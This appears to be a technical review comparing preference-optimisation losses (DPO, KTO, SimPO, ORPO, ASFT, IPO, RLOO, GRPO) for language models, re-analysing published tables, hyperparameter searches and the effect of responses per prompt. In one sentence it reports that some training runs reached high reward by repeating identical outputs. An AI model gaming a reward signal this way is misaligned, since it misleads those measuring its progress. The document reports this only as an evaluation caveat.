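| KTO | 65.8% ± 3.0 | 62.8% ± 1.7 | 5.453 ± 0.017 | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| RPO, squares | 63.3% ± 1.3 | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 5.448 ± 0.011 | 72.1% | 73.7% |

SimPO, DPO and backward KL beat KTO and squared RPO at both model sizes and on both sets of prompts. The order within each group is much less certain. SimPO has the highest test reward at 8B, but DPO leads at 70B, and KTO and squared RPO also swap places.

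The intervals cover variation between training runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. For a win rate of 70% on 1,024 prompts, that uncertainty alone is about ±2.8 points. Some of it cancels when two models answer the same prompts, but a gap of one or two points is still weak evidence of a real difference. DPO and squared RPO differ by 7 points for the 8B model and nearly 10 for the 70B, which is too much for the choice of prompts to explain.

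Backward KL uses the size of each reward gap but showed no clear gain over DPO. However, the two losses hardly differ when eta is large, and the paper does not report the selected eta. Similarly, Li found in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) that none of 20 DPO variants significantly beat the original in a sweep with a 1.5B model.

Tuning may account for part of KTO's deficit. Sun and colleagues searched beta and eta for backward KL, and beta for squared RPO. For KTO, they report one beta and one learning rate at each model size, but no search range. They report no ranges for DPO or SimPO either, so readers cannot check whether all five objectives were tuned equally thoroughly.

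### Backward KL against RLOO

The same team compared two of these distances, backward KL and leave-one-out squares, in online training, with four fresh answers per prompt and the known judge as the reward. Online training with leave-one-out squares is RLOO, so the comparison also tests backward KL against an established reinforcement-learning method.

| Model and loss | Reward, lmsys test | Reward, AlpacaEval | Win rate, lmsys test | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
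|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, backward KL | 5.660 ± 0.030 | 5.685 ± 0.035 | 78.6% ± 0.1 | 77.9% ± 1.0 |
| 8B, RLOO | 5.617 ± 0.008 | 5.672 ± 0.047 | 77.9% ± 0.5 | 74.8% ± 1.1 |
| 70B, backward KL | 5.916 | 5.992 | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| 70B, RLOO | 5.796 | 5.924 | 78.5% | 76.1% |

Backward KL scored higher than RLOO in every comparison, by a wide margin at 70B and a small one at 8B. Its reward also rose faster and its KL divergence more slowly, so Sun and colleagues conclude that it optimises the KL-regularised objective better. Several RLOO runs crashed partway through, but no backward-KL runs did.

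Given the crashes, the learning rate may not have suited RLOO. The team fixed it at 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both losses at 70B, but searched rates from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁷ at 8B. The gap in test win rate was 7.2 points at 70B and 0.7 points at 8B. A crash also shortens training, because the best checkpoint has to come from before it. RLOO at 70B may therefore have needed a lower learning rate more than a different loss. The results cannot settle this because model size changed along with the search, but a 70B RLOO run at a lower rate could.

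RLOO could plausibly need smaller steps, because a few extreme rewards can dominate a batch under its squared distance but not under backward KL.

The searches also covered different ratios of eta to beta, and a higher ratio allows more drift. At 70B, the ratios ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 for backward KL and from about 33 to 1,000 for RLOO, so they overlapped only at 1,000. RLOO therefore had the stronger pull towards the reference policy, relative to the reward, in almost every pairing of settings. A weak penalty is unlikely to explain RLOO's faster drift at 70B, which again suggests that the updates themselves are the cause.

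### Giving ORPO and ASFT the same pipeline as DPO

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) compares eight offline losses. Six already start from an SFT model and have a beta parameter. The other two, ORPO and ASFT, have no beta and train a base model in one stage, on a loss that adds a supervised term to a preference term.

Their preference terms use odds in place of a ratio to a reference policy. Let $p(y) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ be the probability of a response after adjustment for its length, and let $o(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$ be its log-odds. The two losses are

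$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log\sigma\big(o(y_w) - o(y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\big[\log\sigma(o(y_w)) + \log\sigma(-o(y_l))\big]$$

where $\lambda$ weights the preference term. Since the logistic function undoes the log-odds, $\sigma(o(y))$ is just $p(y)$. ASFT's preference term is therefore $-\log p(y_w) - \log(1 - p(y_l))$, which already contains the supervised loss on the preferred response. ORPO's preference term equals the same expression plus

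$$\log\big[p(y_w)(1-p(y_l)) + p(y_l)(1-p(y_w))\big]$$

The quantity in brackets is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive and ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's. Both preference terms thus include some supervised learning, which led the team to ask whether the separate supervised term was necessary.

The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and the UltraFeedback dataset, with the preferred responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the response pairs for preference training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. On the same measure, the SFT model scored 6.7 and DPO scored 23.4.

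| Starting model | Supervised term in the loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (the original method) | Yes | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT model | Yes | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT model | No | 24.1 | 16.4 |

Switching from the original method to the two-stage version raised ORPO's score by 9.3 points, enough to match DPO, and ASFT's by 1.9. Starting from an SFT model did not help by itself (middle row). Scores rose only when the team also removed the supervised term from the second stage. However, the runs from the SFT model used learning rates about a tenth as large as those from the base model. In the middle row, ORPO did best at the highest rate tested, so a higher one might have narrowed the difference.

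The second change added a beta, which makes ORPO's preference term $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[o(y_w) - o(y_l)]\big)$ and scales both of ASFT's log-odds in the same way. A beta of 1 gives the original losses. The team compared the best beta with a beta of 1 at its best learning rate. On summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR task) with Llama 3.2 3B, tuning beta raised the win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, the gains were 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

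On the summaries, DPO had a win rate of 91.2% and ASFT with a tuned beta had 87.2%, which implies about 44% for ASFT with a beta of 1. Comparing DPO with untuned ASFT would therefore have shown a gap of about 47 points, 43 of them due to the untuned beta.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues put all eight losses in one pipeline and classified them by score and by ranking. The score is either a log-ratio to the reference policy or odds-based. The ranking is either pairwise, where the loss depends only on the gap between two scores, or pointwise, where the loss separately pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected response's score down.

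They fine-tuned the Llama models on UltraChat and trained them on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs for the chat tests. For the maths tests they used Qwen 2.5 models and about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions. The table shows each loss at its best settings. TL;DR figures are win rates against reference summaries, and GPT-4o was the judge. Chat figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and maths figures are average success rates over six tests with checkable answers.

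| Loss | Ranking | Score | TL;DR, 3B | Chat, 3B | Chat, 8B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | Log-ratio | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | Log-ratio | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | Log-probability per token | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | Odds | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Log-ratio | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
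| NCA | Pointwise | Log-ratio | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Log-ratio | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | Odds | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

On chat with 8B models, the weakest pairwise loss beat the strongest pointwise one by 3.6 points. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one on Arena-Hard, where pairwise losses scored 19.0 to 21.5 and pointwise ones 13.5 to 17.3, and again with Mistral 7B. The type of score had no consistent effect. ORPO did slightly better than DPO on chat, and the two tied on maths.

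The cleanest comparisons keep the score the same and change only whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. ORPO (pairwise) and ASFT (pointwise) form one such pair, and ORPO is 7.4 points better on chat at 8B. Two more pairs, tested on maths, use scores from AlphaPO and a forward-KL variant of DPO. At 14B, the pairwise version was better by 2.4 points with the AlphaPO score and 0.9 with the forward-KL score. At 7B, the differences were only 0.2 and 0.3 points, which is within the variation between random seeds.

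Cal-DPO combines pairwise and pointwise elements. Its loss has a pairwise term like DPO's, plus two squared terms that tie the preferred and rejected scores to fixed levels. It performed like the pointwise losses on chat, so constraining the level of the scores may be enough to lose the pairwise advantage.

Unequal hyperparameter searches probably do not explain the pairwise losses' lead over the pointwise ones. On chat at 8B, the grids as described come to 18 runs each for DPO and IPO, 24 for ORPO and 7 for SimPO, which had a single learning rate. The pointwise losses had between 24 and 36. The pairwise lead also remains when each loss is scored by the average of its three best settings instead of its single best.

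The range of learning rates is a more serious concern. APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best on chat at 8B with the lowest rate in the search, 3 × 10⁻⁷, and might have improved with an even lower one. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, 10⁻⁶, and might have improved with a higher one. In the 14B maths runs, NCA and Cal-DPO each did best with the lowest learning rate and the smallest beta tested. The size of the pairwise lead is therefore less certain than its direction.

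The starting model also matters. The team repeated the 8B experiment with SFT models trained on 1% to 100% of UltraChat. With about 10% of the data, most losses reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with all of it. Pairwise losses generally did better when the SFT model had been trained on more than 5% of the data. But at 3%, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO, and only DPO and IPO scored higher. An experimenter who used a lightly fine-tuned starting model could have missed the advantage of pairwise losses.

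### What a test with 70 groupings can show

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. If the ranking type made no difference, the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" would be arbitrary. Eight losses can be divided into two labelled groups of four in 70 ways. The test calculates the gap between the group averages for each division and counts how many gaps are at least as large as the observed gap.

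| Benchmark | Pairwise lead, 3B | p, 3B | Pairwise lead, 8B | p, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench (scored from 1 to 10) | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

The smallest p-value this test can give is 0.014 (1 in 70), which occurs exactly when the four pairwise losses take the top four places. It doesn't depend on how large their lead is, so Arena-Hard has the same p-value at both model sizes even though the lead is more than three times as large at 8B.

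The four results at 8B are also not independent confirmations, because all four benchmarks evaluate the same eight models. A standard correction for all eight tests in the table would require a p-value below about 0.006, which no arrangement of eight losses could reach. Five losses in each group would make that threshold reachable, because there would be 252 possible groupings and the minimum p-value would fall to 0.004.

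At 3B, pairwise losses took the top four places on two benchmarks and nearly did so on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but showed no advantage on MT-Bench. Adjusting for length cuts their AlpacaEval lead from 1.51 to 0.49 points, which suggests that much of the raw lead at this size came from longer answers. At 8B, most of the lead remains after the adjustment.

The permutation test assumes that the two groups of losses differ only in being pairwise or pointwise. They also differ in length normalisation, which two of the four pairwise losses use but only one of the pointwise losses does. The matched pairs with identical scores are better evidence on this point than the p-values.

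### The capacity explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose an explanation for why a pointwise loss does worse than a pairwise loss on the same data. It starts from the average score that a model gives to the responses for one prompt, which they call the prompt's bias. Adding the same amount to both responses' scores changes this average but not the ranking. Such a shift changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one.

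If the preferred response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1, DPO's loss with beta at 1 raises the first and lowers the second with gradients of equal size (0.12), so their average does not change. ASFT's preference term raises the first with a gradient of size 0.05 and lowers the second with one of size 0.73, so the average falls. If the scores were 1 and −1 instead, DPO's gradients would be the same size as before and ASFT's would both be 0.27. ASFT's pointwise loss therefore also pushes the average towards zero, even when the model already ranks the pair correctly.

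According to the team, removing the bias uses up some of the network's limited capacity. On a hard task, a small model has too little capacity to remove the bias, so both kinds of loss do equally well. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to remove the bias and learn the hard pairs. Pointwise losses fall behind only between these extremes, where the model has enough capacity to remove the bias but not enough to learn the hard pairs as well.

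A small simulation tested this. Each of 2,000 prompts had two responses with random quality scores, and half of the prompts received a bonus of 0.9 on both responses. Networks with one to eight hidden units learned to rank the responses. Without the bonus, all losses were equally accurate at every network size. With it, their results overlapped at one hidden unit, the pairwise losses became more accurate at three, and this advantage disappeared above four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the bias, as predicted.

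The results from real models support this account less strongly. In the 8B chat runs, differences between prompts made up more of the variation in scores under pairwise losses than under pointwise ones, which fits the account. At 3B the pattern was mixed. The team classed the 3B summarisation task as easy and the 3B chat task as hard only after seeing that both kinds of loss scored similarly. Choosing a measure of difficulty beforehand would make the test fairer.

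The explanation also fits NCA and Cal-DPO less well than ASFT. NCA and Cal-DPO use log-ratio scores, which are zero for every response at the start of training because the policy still equals the reference policy, so there is no bias to remove until training creates some. ASFT's odds-based scores differ between prompts from the start.

NVIDIA's results partly test the capacity account. At 8B, KTO, which also scores responses singly, trailed DPO by 4.7 points in test win rate; a deficit is expected under the pairwise account. If a 70B model is large enough to handle both the bias and the hard pairs, the deficit should have shrunk at that size, but it grew to 12.8 points. Chat may still be of intermediate difficulty for a 70B model, or KTO's settings may have been unsuitable, but this result does not support the capacity account.

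Li's results on school mathematics also vary with model size. With a 1.5B model, KTO scored 51.2% and DPO 49.1%. With a 7B model, KTO scored 80.2% and DPO 83.9%. All the losses used a beta of 0.1 and the same learning rate, and the 7B models used a lighter form of fine-tuning, so these differences could come from the settings as easily as from the ranking type.

### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

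*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader benchmark, but it helps less than its size suggests. It covers 17 algorithms and more than 3,500 training runs. Every run started from a 2B Gemma model trained for the task, which was either summarising Reddit posts or helpful and harmless dialogue. The reward came from a 2B reward model or, for the summaries only, from a fixed rule that combined word overlap with a length penalty. Every algorithm had the same search budget, with three values for each of three settings.

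IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-n cloning, which trains the model to imitate the best of several samples, performed best. DPO ran online, with new preferences collected during training, so its result does not carry over to DPO on stored pairs. The algorithms also differ in how they generate and use samples, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the loss.

The measurement was also coarse. A 7B Gemma model compared each algorithm's answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts, and its judgements were about 70% accurate. If its errors are random, a true difference of 10 points between two algorithms would be measured as only 4. With 200 prompts, the sampling error on a difference is close to 10 points, so the true difference would have to be roughly 24 points to distinguish two algorithms clearly. Some runs also reached a high reward by repeating identical outputs, so Spangher and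 colleagues advise readers to consider win rates and reward curves together.

Most algorithms did best at 10⁻⁷, the lowest learning rate in the search, so a lower rate might change their order. The safest conclusion is that several simple losses are competitive at this scale. IPO's place among them matters for the remaining disagreement between the two controlled studies.

### Why a squared loss failed in one study and worked in another

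With two responses per prompt, squared RPO depends only on the gap between their scores, so it is a pairwise loss. Under the pairwise account, it should perform about as well as DPO, but it had the lowest test win rate of the five losses at 8B. The squared distance alone can't be the reason, because IPO is also a squared loss and performed as well as DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' chat tests.

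What separates the two is the target, which is constant in IPO and varies with the reward in squared RPO. In terms of the log-ratio gap $\Delta$, before multiplication by beta, the targets are

$$\Delta_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{1}{2\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{RPO}} = \frac{\eta\,\big[r^\star(x,y_1) - r^\star(x,y_2)\big]}{\beta}$$

IPO's best beta on chat was 0.001 for all three models, which gives a target of 500. Sun and colleagues searched squared RPO with eta at 1 and beta between 0.003 and 0.1, which gives targets between 6 and 200 for a reward difference of 0.6. Reaching 500 would require a beta of 0.0012, below that range.

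A comparison with backward KL supports the same conclusion. The offline search for backward KL covered ratios of eta to beta from 100 to 100,000, while the search for squared RPO covered 10 to about 333. Most backward-KL settings therefore had an optimal policy further from the SFT model than any the squared loss could target, so the comparison changed both the distance measure and, in effect, the amount of drift allowed. If squared RPO did best at a beta of 0.003, the edge of its range, that would strongly suggest its targets were too small, but the paper does not give the selected value.

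However, a small target does not always lower scores. Li ran IPO with a beta of 0.1, which gives a target of only 5. With the 1.5B model, IPO scored 52.2% on school mathematics, 3 points above DPO, but with the 7B model it scored 2.5 points below DPO. Li's task and training data differ from NVIDIA's, but the result makes it less likely that a small target is the whole explanation.

The spread of the targets may matter more than their average size. When the targets are far away, IPO gives every pair almost equal weight in the gradient, as DPO does at the first step. Squared RPO gives a pair with a reward difference of 1 ten times the weight of a pair with a difference of 0.1. Lowering beta makes both targets larger but leaves this ratio at ten, so no value of beta can turn squared RPO into IPO.

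Weighting pairs in this way should favour large improvements over frequent small ones. The AlpacaEval results at 8B are slight evidence of this, since squared RPO and KTO both had a win rate of 62.8% but squared RPO had the higher reward (5.556 against 5.509). DPO's reward was higher still, at 5.600, so measuring by win rate does not explain squared RPO's weakness.

Two more experiments in NVIDIA's set-up could distinguish these explanations. One would extend the squared-RPO search to much smaller betas. The other would keep the squared distance and the stored pairs but give every pair the same target, as IPO does, over the same range of average targets. If the extended search closed the gap with DPO, the original range was too narrow. If only the constant target closed it, the unequal weighting of pairs was the cause.

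## Changing only the number of responses

Both distances in NVIDIA's loss family work with more than two responses per prompt, so an experimenter can add responses without replacing the objective. But "more responses" can mean four things, and experimenters often change several of them at once. Suppose a developer has 30,000 prompts, samples eight answers to each and trains on four of them.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Effect of raising it |
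|---|---|---|
| N, candidates sampled per prompt | 8 | The best candidate gets better and the worst gets worse |
| K, responses per prompt in the loss | 4 | Each update compares more answers |
| Pairs per prompt | 6 | Each answer takes part in more comparisons |
| Total responses in the loss | 120,000 | The model sees more data and training costs more |

K answers form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of pairs grows faster than K. Eight answers form 28 pairs. If the judge only sorts answers into good and bad, the useful pairs are those with one good answer and one bad one, and eight answers yield at most 16 of these.

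### More candidates make better pairs

Changing N can greatly alter the training data even when K stays at 2. The table gives the expected rewards in standard deviations from the mean, assuming the judge's rewards for one prompt follow a normal distribution.

| N | Best answer | Random other answer | Gap | Worst answer | Gap, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.56 | 1.13 | −0.56 | 1.13 |
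| 4 | 1.03 | −0.34 | 1.37 | −1.03 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 1.42 | −0.20 | 1.63 | −1.42 | 2.85 |
| 200 | 2.75 | −0.01 | 2.76 | −2.75 | 5.49 |

Increasing the number of sampled answers from two to four, and training on all of them, also raises the quality of the best answer in the loss by almost half a standard deviation.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied N while keeping K at 2. They sampled answers from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

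| Starting model | Before DPO | N = 2 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned base | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned base | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

Three more candidates per prompt raised Llama 3 Instruct's score by 13 points, although the loss never used more than two answers. If K, the number of answers the loss uses, had also risen from 2 to 5, a reader could easily have attributed the gain to K.

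Sampling still more answers lowered the same model's score, from 46.9 with 20 answers to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. To find out why, Xiao and colleagues kept the best of the 400 as the chosen answer and varied the rejected one.

| Reward of the rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| 1 below | 48.3 |
| Mean | 48.2 |
| 1 above | 42.3 |
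| 2 above | 28.4 |

They recommend a rejected answer two standard deviations below the mean, which was usually the best choice in their larger experiment with 200 candidates. In this table, though, rejected answers anywhere between that point and the mean do about equally well. The clearly worse choices are the very worst answer and answers nearly as good as the chosen one. This probably explains why their practical recipe works, even though it rejects the worst of five samples, which on average lies only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The recipe chooses the best of all n samples, and scores mostly rose as n increased from 5 to 200.

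Xiao and colleagues suggest that extreme reward gaps saturate the DPO loss, so that the model stops learning from them. But the DPO loss doesn't use the explicit rewards, and its implicit reward gap starts at zero for every pair. More likely, the worst of 400 answers is bad in some obvious way, so the model quickly learns to tell it apart and learns little else. Consistent with this, best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss. They also used the same beta and learning rate for every dataset, so settings that suited five candidates may have suited 400 less well.

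Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict these results in *HPS*. They varied the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 100 for ordinary DPO and for their own method, hard preference sampling (HPS), which favours rejected answers that score close to the preferred answer. The reward comes from a separate evaluator, and the margin is the log-ratio gap between a preferred and a rejected answer.

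| Responses per prompt | DPO, reward | DPO, margin | HPS, reward | HPS, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.432 | 0.17 | 0.431 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.430 | 0.23 | 0.432 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.431 | 0.28 | 0.431 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 0.431 | 0.35 | 0.430 | 2.72 |

This also tests N, because each update uses one preferred and one rejected answer regardless of how many are available. The flat reward is weak evidence that N doesn't matter. The SFT model already scored 0.425, so all of the training moved this measure by less than 0.01. The team also scored the best of five answers from each model, which may further hide differences. The growing margin shows that the model separates given answers more sharply, but the answers it writes scored no higher.

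Their comparison of DPO with a listwise loss comes closer to testing K. The Plackett–Luce loss extends Bradley–Terry to a full ranking by modelling it as a choice of the best answer from the whole list, then the best of the remainder, and so on. Training with this loss took 168 GPU-hours, compared with 63 for pairs, and 20 human raters gave the resulting model's answers an average of 3.69 out of 5, compared with 3.82 for pairs. The study had only 30 questions. The comparison also doesn't isolate K, because the listwise loss trains the model to rank a bad answer above a worse one.

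### Two against four responses in NVIDIA's set-up

Sun and colleagues raised K from 2 to 4 for both of their offline losses. The starting models, prompts and number of steps stayed the same, but the K = 4 arms used about 480,000 responses, twice as many as the K = 2 arms. Each cell shows the result for K = 2 and then for K = 4.

| Model and loss | Win rate, lmsys test | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Reward, lmsys test | Reward, AlpacaEval |
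|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, backward KL | 69.1% → 70.2% | 72.8% → 72.3% | 5.496 → 5.525 | 5.623 → 5.618 |
| 8B, squares | 63.3% → 60.1% | 62.8% → 63.8% | 5.448 → 5.445 | 5.556 → 5.573 |
| 70B, backward KL | 78.7% → 77.1% | 80.9% → 81.0% | 5.774 → 5.788 | 5.910 → 5.921 |
| 70B, squares | 72.1% → 76.1% | 73.7% → 73.4% | 5.710 → 5.740 | 5.863 → 5.878 |

Four of the eight win rates rose and four fell, and Sun and colleagues conclude that K made no significant difference. The rewards slightly favour K = 4. Six of the eight rose, and the average change across all eight was an increase of 0.014, about 6% of the gain over the SFT model from training with K = 2. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely in this set-up, especially as the K = 4 arms also had more data.

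The largest changes occur with the squared loss, and they go in opposite directions at 8B and 70B. At 8B the test win rate fell by 3.2 points while the average reward hardly changed, so the model won less often but by larger margins. The 4-point rise at 70B comes from single runs and does not appear on AlpacaEval, so it may well be noise.

Sun and colleagues explain how they selected pairs but not how they selected the four responses in the K = 4 arms. Using the best response and three random ones, four random ones, or all of a larger N would each be a different experiment.

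How responses are selected matters because it changes what the policy learns. Suppose an untrained policy gives four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and −1. Under the squared loss, pairing the best response with a random other one gives average pushes of +1.33 on the best, −0.33 on each zero-reward response and −0.67 on the worst. With all four in the loss, the zero-reward responses get no push. Under backward KL with a large eta, however, K hardly changes the average update, so there is little for the experiment to detect.

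Two values of K are also too few to show the overall shape of the trend. If results are the same at K = 2 and K = 4, a benefit could still appear at 8 or 16.

### The same candidates with more of them in the loss

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon and Google, used a wider range of K in *GroupDPO*. They scored candidate answers with a reward model and put the top eight in a positive group and the bottom eight in a negative one. Ordinary DPO trained on one random answer from each group, while four group losses trained on all 16 answers. One of these, the All-Pairs loss, averages the DPO loss over all 64 positive–negative pairs. The 32B model used groups of eight.

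| Average over all benchmarks | Gemma 3 4B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| DPO, one random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| All-Pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Range of the four group losses | 31.8–32.8 | 50.9–52.0 | 57.5–59.6 |

Leng and colleagues claim in their abstract that using several responses consistently beats using one pair, but at 4B no group loss beat DPO on the overall average. At 7B and 32B every group loss beat DPO, by 1 to 3.5 points. The gain at 32B came almost entirely from mathematics, where All-Pairs scored 59.6 and DPO 52.8. On the other tasks, All-Pairs scored 59.5 and DPO 59.0. Leng and colleagues used mathematics scores to help pick checkpoints. The gap narrowed when they gave DPO the best and worst responses instead of a random pair, which again shows how much the selection of responses matters.

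Every loss included a supervised term on the positive answers, so models trained with the group losses also learned to imitate eight good answers per prompt, while those trained with DPO imitated one. In an online experiment with a 4B Qwen3 model, without the supervised term, DPO averaged 43.5 on mathematics and the group losses averaged 44.1 to 45.9, except for one that averaged 46.6. The extra imitation therefore can't explain the whole advantage of the group losses, at least in that setting.

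For the 7B OLMo model, most group losses performed better as the number of responses per group (K) grew from 2 to 8, then levelled off at 16. However, the selection rule takes the top and bottom responses, so larger groups include less extreme ones. The results therefore reflect changes in both K and the quality of the selected responses.

The paper gives a clear reason why K should help. Let $g_{\text{pair}}$ be the DPO gradient from one random pair in the group and $g_{\text{AP}}$ the All-Pairs gradient. The second is exactly the average of the first over all the pairs that could have been drawn, so both have the same mean $\mu$, and

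$$\mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}} - \mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{AP}} - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|g_{\text{pair}} - g_{\text{AP}}\|^2$$

The last term can't be negative, so All-Pairs is never noisier than a random pair, and it has the same expected update.

Leave-one-out squares has this property too. Write $c_k = a_k - b_k$ for the mismatch between implicit and explicit reward. Summing the pairwise squared-loss gradients for response $k$ gives

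$$\sum_{j \neq k}(c_k - c_j) = (K-1)\Big(c_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} c_j\Big)$$

which is the leave-one-out gradient apart from a constant. With randomly chosen responses, raising K under this loss removes noise and changes nothing else. Categorical backward KL doesn't reduce to an average over pairs, so there a larger K also changes the loss.

### When more responses should help

In online training, K mainly affects gradient noise. Suppose a batch has $M$ prompts with $K$ fresh answers each. Let $V_b$ measure how much the ideal gradient varies between prompts, and $V_w$ the noise from sampling answers to one prompt. For RLOO, if rewards are only weakly related to the direction of each answer's gradient, the variance of the update is roughly

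$$\frac{1}{M}\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{K-1}\right)$$

If $V_w$ is nine times $V_b$, the bracketed term (in units of $V_b$) falls from 10 to 4 as K goes from 2 to 4, but only from 2.3 to 1.6 as K goes from 8 to 16. The benefit of adding responses shrinks quickly, but the developer pays for every additional one.

With a fixed budget of responses, using more responses per prompt means using fewer prompts. The variance is then proportional to $K\big(V_b + V_w/(K-1)\big)$, which is lowest at $K = 1 + \sqrt{V_w/V_b}$. The best $K$ is 4 in the example, and would be 2 if the two sources of noise, $V_b$ and $V_w$, were equal.

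Offline, the developer has already collected the answers, and K determines how much information training extracts from each prompt. A budget of 120,000 responses could be split in two ways:

| | 60,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 30,000 prompts, 4 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Independent reward gaps | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Steps, at 256 prompts per batch | 234 | 117 |
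| Responses per batch | 512 | 1,024 |

The six pairs from four answers are partly redundant. If a consistent judge prefers A to B and B to C, the preference for A over C follows, and exact scores for four answers give only three independent differences. By this count, the second dataset has 50% more information about the judge, but it has about half as many prompts. The dataset with more prompts may well be better for a chat model that has to handle many kinds of request. If prompts are scarce or expensive to write, collecting more answers per prompt is the obvious way to spend the budget.

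### Group size in GRPO

Most of the recent evidence on K comes from GRPO, a relative of RLOO that subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Developers often use it on tasks with right and wrong answers. Its group size, $G$, corresponds to K. *It Takes Two* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that groups of 2 could match groups of 16, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). When a group has one right and one wrong answer, the normalised rewards are +1 and −1, so the update raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one, much as DPO does.

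Larger groups give the same kind of signal as pairs of one right and one wrong response. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the GRPO gradient for any group is a positively weighted average of the gradients from such pairs.

The guide estimates eight times less generation and about four times faster training, but its figures support a smaller speed-up. If generation takes 60% of training time, cutting it to an eighth makes training about 2.1 times faster, unless the updates also take less time.

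When success is rare or almost certain, groups of two often contribute nothing to training, because the answers are all right or all wrong and every reward equals the mean. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these groups silent and reports that 44% of groups of eight were silent in logged training data. It also shows that a group of $G$ answers, $k$ of them right, gets an update of size $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the contrast between its right and wrong answers. Averaging this over the possible values of $k$ gives the last row below.

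| | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups, 50% success rate | 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| Silent groups, 5% success rate | 90.5% | 66% | 44% |
| Weight of the 5% prompt relative to the 50% prompt | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Group size therefore also changes how much training concentrates on hard prompts. By the same paper's calculation, a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 10 answers to get about 95% of the update it would get from a large group, while a prompt with a 5% success rate needs about 70.

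The number of responses can also change the final policy. For a question with two possible answers and fixed rewards, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of at least $1-\beta$ with groups of two and at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ with very large groups. At $\beta = 0.1$, these bounds are 90% and 99%. If the reward includes a bonus for differing from the rest of the group, two responses may be too few for the bonus to work. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), a group of two gets zero advantage whether it contains two different good answers or two copies of the same one.

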